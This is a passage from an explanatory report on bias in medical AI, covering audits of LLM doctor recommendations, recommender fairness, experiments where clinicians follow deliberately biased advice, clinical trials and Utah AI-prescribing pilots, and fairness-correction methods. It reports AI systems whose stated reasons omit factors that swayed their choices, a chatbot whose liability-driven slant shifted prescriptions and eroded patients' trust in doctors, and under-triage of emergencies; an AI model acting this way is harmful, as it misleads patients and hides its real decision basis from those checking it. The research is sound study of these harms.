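| East Asian name instead of white | +0.3 (not significant) | $1 |

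The dollar figures are rough because the fee did not have a steady effect. A doctor lost 14.5 points for the first extra $50 and only 5.6 for the next $50.

Names had smaller effects than ratings, but a doctor with a Hispanic woman's name was still 5.7 percentage points more likely to be picked than one with a white man's name. Since the average chance was 20%, the results imply that the models picked white men about 17.7% of the time and Hispanic women about 23.3%, or nearly a third more often. Appearing fifth in the list instead of first lowered a doctor's chance by 6.2 points, so whoever decides the order of an insurer's directory could influence the chatbot's choice more than most names do.

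Gillani and Baig contrast this with human discrimination against women and minority doctors. The main studies they cite for the contrast concern names on job applications, not patients choosing doctors, which weakens it. They suggest that developers may have overcorrected when training models to be fair, but they did not test this explanation.

The exact size of each group's advantage is uncertain because the researchers used four first names and four surnames for each combination of sex and ethnicity, and the models favoured some names over others within the same combination. The pain and restaurant audits had the same problem. The study's margins of error do not account for the choice of names, so a different set could shift the results by more than those margins suggest. The comparison of women with men is more reliable because it averages over many more names.

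The models' preference for highly rated doctors may matter more for fairness than their preference for certain names. Raising a doctor's rating from 4.3 to 4.7 added about 23 points, roughly nine times the effect of a female name. If patients rate some doctors lower because of prejudice, the models' recommendations would reflect that prejudice, and the small advantage for minority names would not make up for it. The audit could not detect this because it assigned ratings at random.

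Choosing a doctor without regard to ethnicity is not always best for the patient. Obermeyer and colleagues describe a trial in which Black patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when randomly assigned to a Black doctor than to a white one. Gillani and Baig did not state the patient's ethnicity in their prompts, so their results do not show whether a chatbot would take it into account.

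### What the models gave as their reasons

The models had to explain each choice in a sentence or two. Depending on the model, 57% to 91% of the explanations mentioned the rating and 42% to 56% mentioned the price. Sex and ethnicity each came up in at most 0.03% of explanations, and position in the list came up in at most 4%.

This agrees with *Disparity Laundering*, where no explanation mentioned race. However, a two-sentence explanation has room only for the main reasons, and a name was rarely the main reason. The omission is therefore weak evidence of concealment, but a patient reading the explanations would still not notice the pattern, which is visible only when many choices are compared.

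Six of the seven models were small open ones, with roughly three to eight billion parameters, and the seventh was GPT-4o mini. Patients mostly use larger commercial assistants. Results differed between models, and Gemma 3 showed almost no preference for women. The panel had no reasoning model because the one candidate, a version of DeepSeek-R1, reached its output limit before naming a doctor.

Gillani and Baig also ran a small pilot on four Claude models, including Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, giving each model 50 sets of doctors. All four again chose women more often than men (22% to 24% of the women, against 16% to 19% of the men). They also chose 31% to 36% of the doctors with East Asian names, but 9% to 13% of those with Black names. The main test did not show this difference.

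That gap is striking, but chance could explain much of it. The pilot included only about 50 doctors from each ethnic group, and the reported shares are not adjusted for ratings or fees. If the East Asian doctors happened to have better ratings, every model would have favoured them. The four models' agreement does not rule this out, because they were all given the same 50 sets. The pilot also ran inside a coding tool instead of under the main test's conditions. A full run on current models would show whether the gap holds.

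### Stories of recovery from mental illness

Software can also recommend what patients read or watch. NarraGive is a British system that suggests true stories of recovery to people with mental health problems, in text, audio, video or pictures. Slade, Rennick-Egglestone and colleagues evaluated it in *The Implementation of Recommender Systems for Mental Health Recovery Narratives* (2024), using data from two trials in England. One had 739 participants with recent experience of psychosis, and the other had 1,023 with other mental health problems.

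After each story, the website's users rated how hopeful it had left them feeling. About one in ten ratings was "less hopeful than before", so a poor recommendation can do some harm.

The researchers compared three algorithms. One used content-based filtering on each story's themes and narrator. The other two, SVD and SVD++, used collaborative filtering. The researchers trained each algorithm on three quarters of the ratings and had it predict the rest.

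Their test of unfairness concentrated on ratings that the software predicted too high, because these could lead it to recommend a story that disappoints or upsets someone. They compared the excess in two groups, A and B, with a measure that works roughly as follows for each story:

gap = | max(0, predicted − actual in A) − max(0, predicted − actual in B) |

The final score is the average gap over all stories, so zero is ideal. Suppose the software predicts that women will rate a story 2.0 on average and men 1.8, but women rate it 1.5 and men 1.9. The excess is 0.5 for women and zero for men, so the gap for this story is 0.5.

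The study compared women and people of other genders with men, and everyone else with White British participants. These are the results for hopefulness:

| Trial and comparison | Content-based | SVD | SVD++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, by gender | 0.429 | 0.375 | 0.371 |
| Psychosis, by ethnicity | 0.395 | 0.345 | 0.338 |
| Other problems, by gender | 0.387 | 0.327 | 0.317 |
| Other problems, by ethnicity | 0.399 | 0.343 | 0.345 |

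Collaborative filtering had the smaller gap in every comparison, by about 13% to 18%. It was also slightly more accurate overall, with an average error of about 0.65 points against 0.69. This is a little surprising, since collaborative filtering depends on other users' behaviour and one might expect it to serve minorities worse.

The scores do not show which group fared worse, because the formula leaves out the direction of the gap and the study does not report accuracy separately for each group. A story that misled only men would count the same as one that misled only women. The ethnicity comparison also puts Irish, Indian and Black Caribbean participants in one group, which could hide opposite effects.

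Much of the gap may be noise. The typical rated story had only two or three ratings, so a test on a quarter of the data often relied on one person's rating. One unusual rating would create a gap even if the software treated both groups alike. A more accurate algorithm would have smaller random errors and so a lower score, which may partly explain why collaborative filtering looked fairer. Randomly reassigning participants to groups and recalculating the score would show how large a gap chance alone produces.

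A shortage of ratings also limited which stories the software could suggest. By the end of the psychosis trial, participants had rated 375 of the 657 stories, and the algorithms could not recommend the rest in the evaluation. Three more stories had so few and such low ratings that no algorithm recommended them to anyone. NarraGive's website reduced the problem by letting people browse the collection or ask for a random story. Slade and colleagues recommend such alternatives to prevent feedback loops.

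### Starting with ratings from the intended users

A new recommender has no ratings, which developers call the cold start problem. They often fill the gap with public data, but if those data come mostly from white users, the first suggestions may suit other people badly. Sehgal, Huang and colleagues (2022) were building an app to recommend articles on preventing disease to African American and Hispanic adults. They found no suitable public data, so they tried collecting the first ratings from people like the intended users, as they describe in *The Benefits of Crowdsourcing to Seed and Align an Algorithm*.

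The researchers recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In 64 days they got usable answers from 500 Black and 485 Hispanic adults, at $6.74 each. Participants chose three health goals, then rated articles from a US government website on how important the information was and how feasible it would be to use.

The method produced far more data per item than the recovery-story trials did. Each person had to rate at least 15 of the 92 articles, giving an average of about 160 ratings per article. Black and Hispanic participants both ranked an article on reducing the risk of stroke first for importance and for feasibility, but only two articles appeared in both groups' top five for importance. Black participants' top five included an article on preventing infections during medical care, while Hispanic participants' included one on checking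 blood pressure.

The study had no white comparison group, so it does not show that general data would have produced worse suggestions. The participants also differed from many likely users of the app. Their average age was 32, and most had at least some college education. An app that learned from them might underrate articles that matter more to older people.

Sehgal and colleagues argue against the common practice of leaving race out of the algorithm's data, because they think race and ethnicity matter for health and for which articles people find relevant. A group's actual ratings are better evidence than the stereotypes behind the restaurant recommendations, but they still reflect an average. The researchers expect the app to adjust as each person rates articles. They plan to compare it with a version that starts from general data and another that starts with no data.

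## What happens to patients when biased advice is followed?

Biased advice harms a patient only if someone acts on it, the patient's care changes as a result, and the new care is worse. There is less evidence for each successive step. Audits have found many differences in the advice itself, and experiments show that doctors often follow wrong advice. One large trial found that a slant in a chatbot's advice changed real prescriptions and tests. Much less is known about the effect on health. In 2026, *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* still listed outcomes in real patients as a question for future research.

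Biased advice harms fewer patients than it reaches, because clinicians ignore some of it and some does no lasting harm when followed. Suppose a triage tool wrongly rates 5% of seriously ill women as less urgent but rates similar men correctly. If nurses accept the wrong rating 60% of the time, and the delay does lasting harm to one in ten of the women affected, the tool harms three in every 1,000 seriously ill women. An audit can find the 5% gap with a few thousand test cases, but a trial would need far more patients to detect the harm.

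### Do clinicians correct biased advice?

In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) asked 438 clinicians and 516 other people to each read eight invented calls to a crisis hotline about a man in a mental health emergency. For each call, participants chose whether to send medical help or the police. The researchers told them to call the police only if the man might turn violent, and randomly varied whether he was Black or white and whether the text mentioned that he was Muslim.

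Some participants got no AI advice. Others got advice from a version of GPT-2 that the researchers had trained, using only 2,000 short example sentences, to suggest calling the police more often for Black and Muslim men. The advice was either an instruction to call the police or a flag that the call carried a risk of violence. The table shows the odds of calling the police for a Black man relative to a white man, and for a Muslim man relative to one whose religion the text did not mention.

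| Participants | Man in crisis | No AI | Biased instruction | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | Black | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| Clinicians | Muslim | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Others | Black | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Others | Muslim | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

Only the differences in the "biased instruction" column were statistically significant. If clinicians called the police for 30% of white men, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean they called the police for about 40% of Black men. Medical training did not clearly protect against the bias.

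The result for flags is encouraging but less certain. Among clinicians, the margin of error for Black men ran from 0.76 to 1.65, so the effect of flags could still be as large as that of instructions. Clinicians also followed flags from an unbiased version of the model. Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians ignored the biased model's flags because it recommended calling the police unreasonably often. If so, they might follow a model with a subtler bias.

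Biased advice can lead clinicians to misdiagnose patients. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing patients' breathing problems. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Advice from an ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while advice from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points.

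One of the biased models rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray the model had relied on. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in older patients. Clinicians who saw them still lost 9.1 points, and the small improvement over the other half could be due to chance.

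A hospital that tracks only average accuracy could miss this harm. If a model had such a flaw for one patient in ten and worked normally for the rest, these figures imply that clinicians' average accuracy would still rise by about 1.5 points, while their accuracy for the affected patients would fall by 11. The average would fall only if the flaw affected more than about a fifth of patients.

Doctors also follow wrong advice from LLMs. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half of them received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the cases, and they scored 14 points lower than the other half. The gap in those three cases was probably about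 twice as large, since the suggestions for the other three were sound.

A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, used ChatGPT-5.1 with 72 doctors and again put errors in half the cases. Doctors who saw accuracy ratings beside the advice scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not, so the group without ratings probably accepted errors they could have caught.

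Experience only partly protects radiologists from following wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

People can also keep making a biased tool's errors after they stop using it. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, had participants classify tissue samples for an invented disease by judging which of two cell colours was more common, which is easy to do without help. In the researchers' earlier work, people who had used a biased AI went on making its errors when they worked alone. Warnings reduced this effect in the new experiments, but people who had been warned still made more mistakes than people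 who never had AI help. The first of these experiments used university students, so doctors making familiar diagnoses might resist the bias better. If they did not, staff could keep repeating a tool's errors after a hospital withdrew it.

### What happens in real clinics?

The best evidence that biased advice changes care comes from a month-long experiment at a large public hospital in China. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied more than 10,000 outpatient visits and randomly offered some patients a chatbot to consult before they saw the doctor. The chatbot's advice was cautious about drugs and favoured tests. It attached a caution to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics, but recommended tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. The researchers attribute this to developers' fear of legal liability.

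Patients' care shifted the same way. Among those offered the chatbot, the share who received a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points from 87%, and the share who had a test rose by 2.7 points from 23%. Only 17% of them used it. If the offer affected nobody else, the effect among users was about six times as large:

4.6 / 0.17 = 27 points fewer prescriptions

2.7 / 0.17 = 16 points more tests

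The effects came mostly from doctors who described themselves as open to patients' views. Doctors who valued strict authority hardly changed what they did.

This slant applied to everyone, so the trial does not measure bias between groups, but it does show one way such a bias could affect patients. If a chatbot gave the same slanted advice only to women, they would probably receive fewer prescriptions than men from the same doctors, even if the doctors never used the chatbot or knew it was biased. Younger, male and employed patients were more likely to use the chatbot, and its effects did not spread to other patients, so any benefit or harm would also fall unevenly.

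Chen and colleagues found no sign of worse health in the short term. Patients offered the chatbot were slightly less likely to return within two weeks, which could mean they were healthier or had gone elsewhere for care. Some of the missing prescriptions may have been unnecessary antibiotics.

Doctors do not always adopt an AI's suggestions. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a chatbot assessed patients before they saw a specialist. A classifier did little better than chance at telling from doctors' notes which doctors had received the chatbot's help. Doctors may copy an AI less often in a real clinic than in an experiment with a handful of written cases.

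Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, measured patient outcomes in a trial of 9,691 patients at 16 primary care facilities in Kenya. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and do much of the work of doctors there, used medical records software with or without advice from an LLM. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the LLM group and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and staff, the estimate favoured the LLM group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The effect did not vary detectably by age or sex.

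Clinicians in this trial often rejected good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the LLM's most serious alerts and rated 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of those cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered most of the clinicians' decisions unjustified.

The trial was too small to find rare harms. A difference of three patients in 1,000, as in the triage example, is about as large as the random variation expected with some 4,650 patients in each group. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in events such as death or hospital admission would take more than 100,000 patients. Detecting whether such harms fall more on one ethnic group or sex would take even more patients.

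### Do patients follow the advice?

When a patient asks a chatbot directly, no clinician checks the advice before the patient decides what to do. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios to assess as if they had happened at home. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used their usual methods, mostly web searches.

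When given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, which was worse than people without them. The models' users were no better than people without them at deciding whether to stay at home, see a doctor or call an ambulance. Many users left out important symptoms when they described the scenario to the models. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds of the conversations, but people often failed to pick it out.

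Patients sometimes ignore what chatbots tell them, so some biased advice will have no effect. Conversations with chatbots could also create new inequality, because people who know which symptoms matter and can describe them clearly get better advice. The study used models from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions.

### What kinds of harm are documented?

**Missed or late treatment** is the best documented harm, though the strongest cases predate LLMs. Because of the old kidney formula, thousands of Black patients lost time in the transplant queue. The care-management algorithm kept others out of a programme, but Obermeyer and colleagues did not measure how this affected their health.

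For LLMs, harm to patients is still predicted from test cases. The University of Nebraska Medical Center reports in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that, in the test mentioned earlier, the service rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were, including diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood. When someone in the case played down the symptoms, the odds of less urgent advice rose almost twelvefold (epocrates, *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation*, 2026). People who play down their symptoms could therefore get worse advice, whatever group they belong to.

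**Unneeded tests and psychiatric referrals** are only partly documented. Real patients in the Chinese trial had extra tests, and some of the increase lasted for months, but nobody established how many of the tests were unnecessary. The excess mental health referrals for homeless and transgender patients appeared in invented or replayed cases. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* warns that such differences could lead to misdiagnosis. For example, a homeless man with bowel disease might see a psychiatrist while his disease gets worse.

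**Advice that a patient cannot follow** has appeared in conversations with human study participants, though not with real patients. In Bean and colleagues' study, one model gave a British participant an incomplete US phone number to call, along with "Triple Zero", the Australian emergency line. In a real emergency, that could delay help by minutes. Diet and exercise plans that assume a patient has money, transport or access to particular foods are a more common example, though their effect on health is still only predicted.

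There is some evidence of **lost trust** from real care. Patients offered the Chinese chatbot were less satisfied with their doctors and less inclined to follow their instructions, although the survey was small and some of its estimates were imprecise. The chatbot's advice had turned patients against their doctors, but it was not biased against any group. *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* notes that patients from marginalised groups often arrive after repeated biased encounters. A stereotyped answer from a chatbot could make them even less willing to seek care, but this is also still a prediction.

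### Where does advice reach patients without review?

General chatbots are by far the largest channel. Chen and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 230 million people discuss their health with ChatGPT each week. No clinician checks those answers, though patients still need a clinician to get a prescription.

Utah has begun to remove that last check for some drugs. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a one-year pilot in which an app from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults without an office visit. The software works from photographs of the face and structured medical information. It can choose only from treatments approved in advance, all of which go on the skin, and it does not handle severe acne. Oversight loosens in three stages:

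| Stage | Patients | Physician's role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | 500 | Reviews prescriptions daily, after the software has issued them |
| 3 | Later patients | Reviews a sample each week |

The risk from any one prescription is low. *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) bars the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for physical, medical or legal harm. It also states that the pilot is not a state endorsement. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, questions whether the software is a medical device that needs federal approval, which a state cannot waive.

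The staged reviews may not be good at finding bias. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the software's recommendations, but a 96% agreement rate could mean 98% for nine tenths of patients and 78% for the remaining tenth. The first stage would include about ten patients from that tenth, and two or three disagreements among ten people would look like chance. Physicians can also make the same errors as the software, since they are less accurate at diagnosing skin disease on darker skin. Bias would be easier to see if reviewers compared results by skin tone at every stage and checked them against something other than one physician's opinion.

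An earlier Utah pilot, run by the company Doctronic, renews existing prescriptions. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter raising concerns about it, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The consumer group Public Citizen argues in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that renewals are not low-risk, because someone has to judge whether the patient's condition has changed, blood tests are overdue or a new drug interacts with the old one. Ana's diabetes and blood pressure drugs would need these checks.

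About three months into the Doctronic pilot, Utah had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the state Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. A licensed practitioner still authorised every renewal at that point, so this record is little evidence of how the software would perform alone. The office planned to look at effects on specific groups of patients later. Two more pilots have not yet started. One would renew prescriptions, and the other would design exercise and care plans for women with pelvic floor problems.

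### Is AI advice worse than ordinary care?

Patients who avoid biased software may still get biased advice from a doctor. *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* describes an experiment in which actors posing as patients with cancer pain visited doctors unannounced. Doctors with stronger implicit racial bias prescribed opioids less often to Black patients and more often to white ones. In a study described in *Artificial intelligence in cardiology*, Black women eligible for statins had about half the odds of reporting that they took them. Software with a small bias could therefore be an improvement on existing care.

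In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 50 US doctors watched a video of an actor with chest pain, who was either a white man or a Black woman. Their accuracy rose after they saw GPT-4's advice, from 47% to 65% for the man and from 63% to 80% for the woman. These similar gains show that the doctors used fair advice evenly. The prepared advice did not differ between the two patients, so the experiment did not test whether doctors would resist biased advice. It also had only one case and 25 doctors for each patient.

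AI advice designed to be fair can still widen the gap in diagnostic accuracy between light and dark skin. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care doctors diagnosed skin diseases from photographs. Without AI support, both groups were four percentage points less accurate on dark skin. Support from an AI designed to be fair raised both groups' accuracy by more than a third, but it helped the primary care doctors more with light skin than with dark. If, for example, their accuracy had risen from 21% to 30% on light skin and from 17% to 24% on dark, the gap would have grown from four points to six, but patients with dark skin would still have been diagnosed more accurately than before.

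It therefore makes sense to compare AI advice with the care each group would otherwise get, and to check whether the group gains and whether the gap between groups grows. Imperfect advice is easier to defend when a patient would otherwise get no care. In Adam's hotline experiment, however, decisions made without the software showed no detectable bias, and the software made them worse.

Doctors vary, so a patient whom one doctor dismisses may get proper treatment from the next. A model used across many hospitals would make the same mistake in all of them, even where it is less biased than the average doctor. A second opinion from another hospital could then repeat the error.

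## What reduces the bias, and at what cost?

When developers correct a shared model, the correction reaches every hospital that uses it. They can change the training data, the way the model trains, or the rule that turns its scores into advice. In tests on patient records, all three methods usually narrowed the gaps between groups, but often by increasing errors for some patients, sometimes the ones the developers wanted to help.

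Two remedies from earlier sections largely avoided this tradeoff. Changing what the care-management algorithm predicted removed most of its measured bias, and removing race from kidney scores ended a delay in Black patients' entry to the transplant queue. Both worked because researchers had found a specific wrong number and could replace it. The methods below are for the more common case where a gap is visible but its cause is unclear.

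Most tests of these methods used models that predict an event, such as a death, rather than recommenders that choose from a list. The methods should carry over, because a medication recommender also calculates a probability and compares it with a cut-off.

### Adding and rebalancing records

If a model has too few records of some patients, the obvious remedy is to add more. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, tested this on intensive-care records from 12 US hospitals. For each hospital, they trained a model on 1,000 of its patients, then added 1,000 patients from another hospital and measured how accuracy changed for each racial group at the first hospital.

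The table shows the average change, in percentage points, for the most helpful, the middling and the most harmful addition.

| Patients | Best addition | Median | Worst addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +4.2 | +0.6 | −4.1 |
| White | +2.3 | +0.7 | −3.4 |
| Other | +6.1 | +1.2 | −3.4 |

A typical addition had very little effect, and a bad one harmed Black patients about as much as a good one helped them. Overall accuracy was a poor guide to accuracy for each group. At one hospital, every addition made the model more accurate overall and for Black and white patients, but almost every addition made it less accurate for patients recorded as "other".

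The researchers then looked for a rule that would pick the right hospital in advance. They tried choosing the hospital with the most patients from the target group, the one with the highest share of them, and the one whose patients most resembled those at the first hospital. None of these rules reliably predicted an improvement.

A measure that they call mean discrepancy worked better. It is the difference between how often the model predicts an event in a group and how often the event happens there:

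discrepancy = | share predicted − true share |

accuracy ≤ 1 − discrepancy

If 10% of a hospital's Black patients die but the model predicts death for 25%, at least 15% of its predictions for them must be wrong, so its accuracy for them cannot exceed 85%. In every minority group, additions that reduced the gap between predicted and actual death rates tended to raise accuracy.

This is partly true by arithmetic, since the discrepancy is itself a kind of error. The discrepancy is also hard to use, because to calculate it a developer needs to know what happened to local patients from the group in question, and a shortage of such records is usually the reason for adding data.

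Small samples make all these results uncertain. At one of the 12 hospitals, fewer than 5% of patients were Black. A test on 400 patients would include about 18 Black patients, so one more or one fewer correct prediction would change the accuracy for that group by over five points. The researchers repeated each test on five different splits of the data, which reduces the uncertainty but does not remove it. In a second experiment on MIMIC-IV, adding emergency admissions to a model for urgent admissions lowered accuracy by 4.2 points for Black patients and barely changed it overall, but the urgent group contained only 17 Black patients.

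Tan and colleagues also tried calibration, which adjusts a finished model's probabilities so that, for example, 20% of the patients with a predicted risk of 20% go on to have the event. They conclude that calibration and well-chosen data work best together, but their figures support this only in part. Calibration turned the worst case for white patients from a loss of 3.4 points into a gain of 1.2, but it increased the worst loss for Black patients from 4.1 to 5.9 points and for "other" patients from 3.4 to 13.0. They calibrated on only 200 records, and at most of the hospitals the large majority of patients were white, which may explain the difference.

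### Changing how the model trains

A developer who cannot get more data can give the existing records different weights. Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues (2026) did this in *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, using records of 366,825 courses of outpatient treatment for opioid addiction in the United States with medication such as methadone. Their models predicted which patients would drop out, so that a clinic could offer them reminders, counselling or help with transport.

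In the records, 60% of Black patients and 53% of white patients dropped out. Reweighting gives each record a weight that depends on the patient's group, a, and on what happened to the patient, y:

w(a, y) = P(A = a) × P(Y = y) / P(A = a, Y = y)

Each weight is how common a combination of group and outcome would be if the two were unrelated, divided by how common it actually is. In these data, a Black patient who dropped out counts as 0.90 of a record and a Black patient who did not counts as 1.15. The weights for white patients are 1.02 and 0.98. The weighted dropout rate is 54% in both groups, so the model is less likely to treat race as a sign of dropping out.

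That helps if the original difference came from poor access to care that a clinic could fix, but it helps less if the model should respond to the difference by offering more support to the group that needs it.

A fairness constraint is more direct. The developer chooses the largest acceptable gap, ε, and looks for the most accurate model, f, that stays within it:

minimise error(f), subject to | gap(f) | ≤ ε

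Wang and colleagues' method trains a model, measures the gap, gives more weight to the records that would reduce it, and trains again. After many rounds, it keeps several models and picks one at random for each prediction. Two identical patients could therefore get different advice, which a doctor would find hard to explain.

A fairness penalty is a softer version. Training normally reduces only the prediction error, but here it reduces a sum:

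total loss = prediction error + λ × unfairness

In *Equitable Electronic Health Record Prediction with FAME*, Hooman, Wu and colleagues (2025) added a penalty for unfairness, measured by how far each group's error rate strayed from the overall rate. The penalty is weighted by λ, and a larger λ puts more emphasis on fairness. They tested it on 33,721 intensive-care patients in MIMIC-III, together with a method that gives more influence to the types of data that produce fairer predictions.

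When the model predicted deaths, its error rates differed between groups by 4.3% on average, compared with 5.8% to 16.1% for four other ways of reducing bias. It was also slightly better at ranking patients by risk. The best value of λ was 0.8, while 1.0 made both accuracy and fairness worse. These results may be too good, because the same model predicted long hospital stays perfectly, which usually means that information about the answer has slipped into the inputs. The predictions of death look more plausible, but they came from the same data and need repeating elsewhere.

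In a large comparison, Pfohl (2020) reported that penalties for unfairness made clinical models less accurate and introduced differences in calibration between groups. A predicted risk of 20% could then correspond to different actual risks in different groups, and a doctor would have no way to tell.

One reason for these drawbacks is that a simple penalty treats every difference between groups as unfair. *A pipeline for enabling path-specific causal fairness in observational health data* (2026) instead sorts the variables in a patient's record by their place in the chain of causes that links race or sex to the outcome, so developers can correct some routes and leave others alone. For example, they might remove a direct effect of race on the prediction but keep an effect that runs through a patient's other illnesses. Somebody still has to decide which routes are fair, and people would disagree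 about some of them, such as access to care.

### Separate cut-offs for each group

The last place to intervene is the cut-off. Software flags a patient if the risk score, s, reaches a cut-off, τ, and a developer can set a different one for each group, a:

flag the patient if s ≥ τₐ

In the earlier example of a drug that everyone needed, a single cut-off of 0.7 left out group B. With cut-offs of 0.7 for group A and 0.5 for group B, the system would have recommended the drug to everyone.

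This method needs no retraining, so a hospital can apply it to software it bought. But the software needs data on each patient's group whenever it gives advice. Two patients with the same score can also get different advice purely because of race, which was the objection to the old kidney formula.

### The three methods compared

Wang and colleagues tried reweighting, a constraint and separate cut-offs on the same data. The table gives results for the most accurate of their four model types. A false alarm is a patient the model flagged who did not drop out.

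| Method | False alarms, white | False alarms, Black | Gap (points) | Dropouts caught, white | Dropouts caught, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 30.1% | 56.9% | 26.8 | 55.6% | 78.6% |
| Reweighting | 33.7% | 36.9% | 3.2 | 59.5% | 60.6% |
| Constraint | 49.9% | 54.2% | 4.3 | 74.9% | 76.3% |
| Separate cut-offs | 37.1% | 38.4% | 1.4 | 62.2% | 61.7% |

The uncorrected model exaggerated a real difference. These rates imply that it flagged about 70% of Black patients and 44% of white patients, although 60% and 53% actually dropped out. Deleting race from the inputs shrank the gap in false alarms from 27 to 16 percentage points and hardly affected how well the model ranked patients. The remaining gap probably persisted because other inputs, such as age, employment and type of drug use, still indicated race.

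All three corrections removed most of the gap, and overall accuracy stayed between 62% and 64%. By the measures developers usually report, the corrections caused almost no loss in performance.

The last two columns show the drawbacks. After reweighting, the model caught 61% of Black dropouts, down from 79%. Among 1,000 Black patients, it would raise about 80 fewer false alarms but miss 109 more dropouts. If a flag leads to a phone call and a bus ticket, this is a bad trade, because a false alarm wastes a little money while dropping out raises the risk of a fatal overdose. If a flag leads staff to treat someone as unreliable, avoiding false alarms may matter more. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that different errors have different consequences, but their data cannot show what a clinic would do with a flag.

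The constraint kept nearly all the benefit for Black patients and caught many more white dropouts. But false alarms among white patients rose from 30% to 50%, and the clinic would have to follow up about 64% of its patients instead of 48%, which many of these programmes do not have the staff to do.

In another test, the gap nearly closed because the models made more mistakes for both groups. The models predicted who would stay in treatment for more than 180 days, where the dangerous mistake is predicting that someone will stay who then leaves. One type of model made this mistake for 11% of white patients and 25% of Black patients who left early. Separate cut-offs for each group narrowed the gap from 14 points to about one by raising the rates to 40% and 42%, so reporting only the gap would make this look like a success.

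Separate cut-offs also failed in one of the four types of model, a small neural network, leaving a 20-point gap in false alarms about dropping out. The network's scores were probably too close to 0 or 1 for changing the cut-off to reclassify many patients.

Even the false alarms are uncertain, because the study counted patients as not having dropped out if the clinic expelled them or if they went to prison or died. Some of the "false alarms" were therefore people whose treatment ended badly. If that happened to Black patients more often, the model's original advice was less wrong than the 27-point gap suggests.

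### Why fixing one gap can widen another

A correction for sex can make racial differences worse, because it may help some women much more than others. Suppose software detects a disease in four equally large groups of patients who have it, and a developer corrects it until women and men do equally well:

| Share of patients detected | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 80% | 80% |
| Black men | 80% | 80% |
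| White women | 70% | 95% |
| Black women | 60% | 65% |
| Gap between men and women | 15 points | 0 |
| Gap between white and Black patients | 5 points | 15 points |

The correction closed the gap between men and women, mostly by helping white women, whose records might be fuller. The racial gap tripled, which a developer who checked only for differences by sex would not see.

This also happens in real data. In a study by Yoon and Kwak, cited in *Beyond Demographic Balance* (Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues, 2026), correcting for race or sex alone changed the results for the other attribute. Al Noman and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care at the Boston hospital that supplied the MIMIC data. They corrected for ethnicity, sex and insurance together by retraining the last part of the model on equal numbers of patients from every combination of the three.

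False alarms fell from about 31% to 23% for patients on Medicare, the US insurance programme mainly for older people, and from about 23% to 18% for other patients. The model still detected at least about 80% of deaths in each insurance group. This was a better trade-off than most of the corrections in the opioid study achieved.

Reweighting did much worse here. It almost eliminated false alarms, but detected only about 15% to 45% of deaths, depending on the ethnic group, compared with 70% to 96% for the other methods. Its overall accuracy still looked excellent because only 11% of the patients died, so a model that predicted everyone would survive would have been right 89% of the time. This kind of method can therefore be reasonable for one task but dangerous for another.

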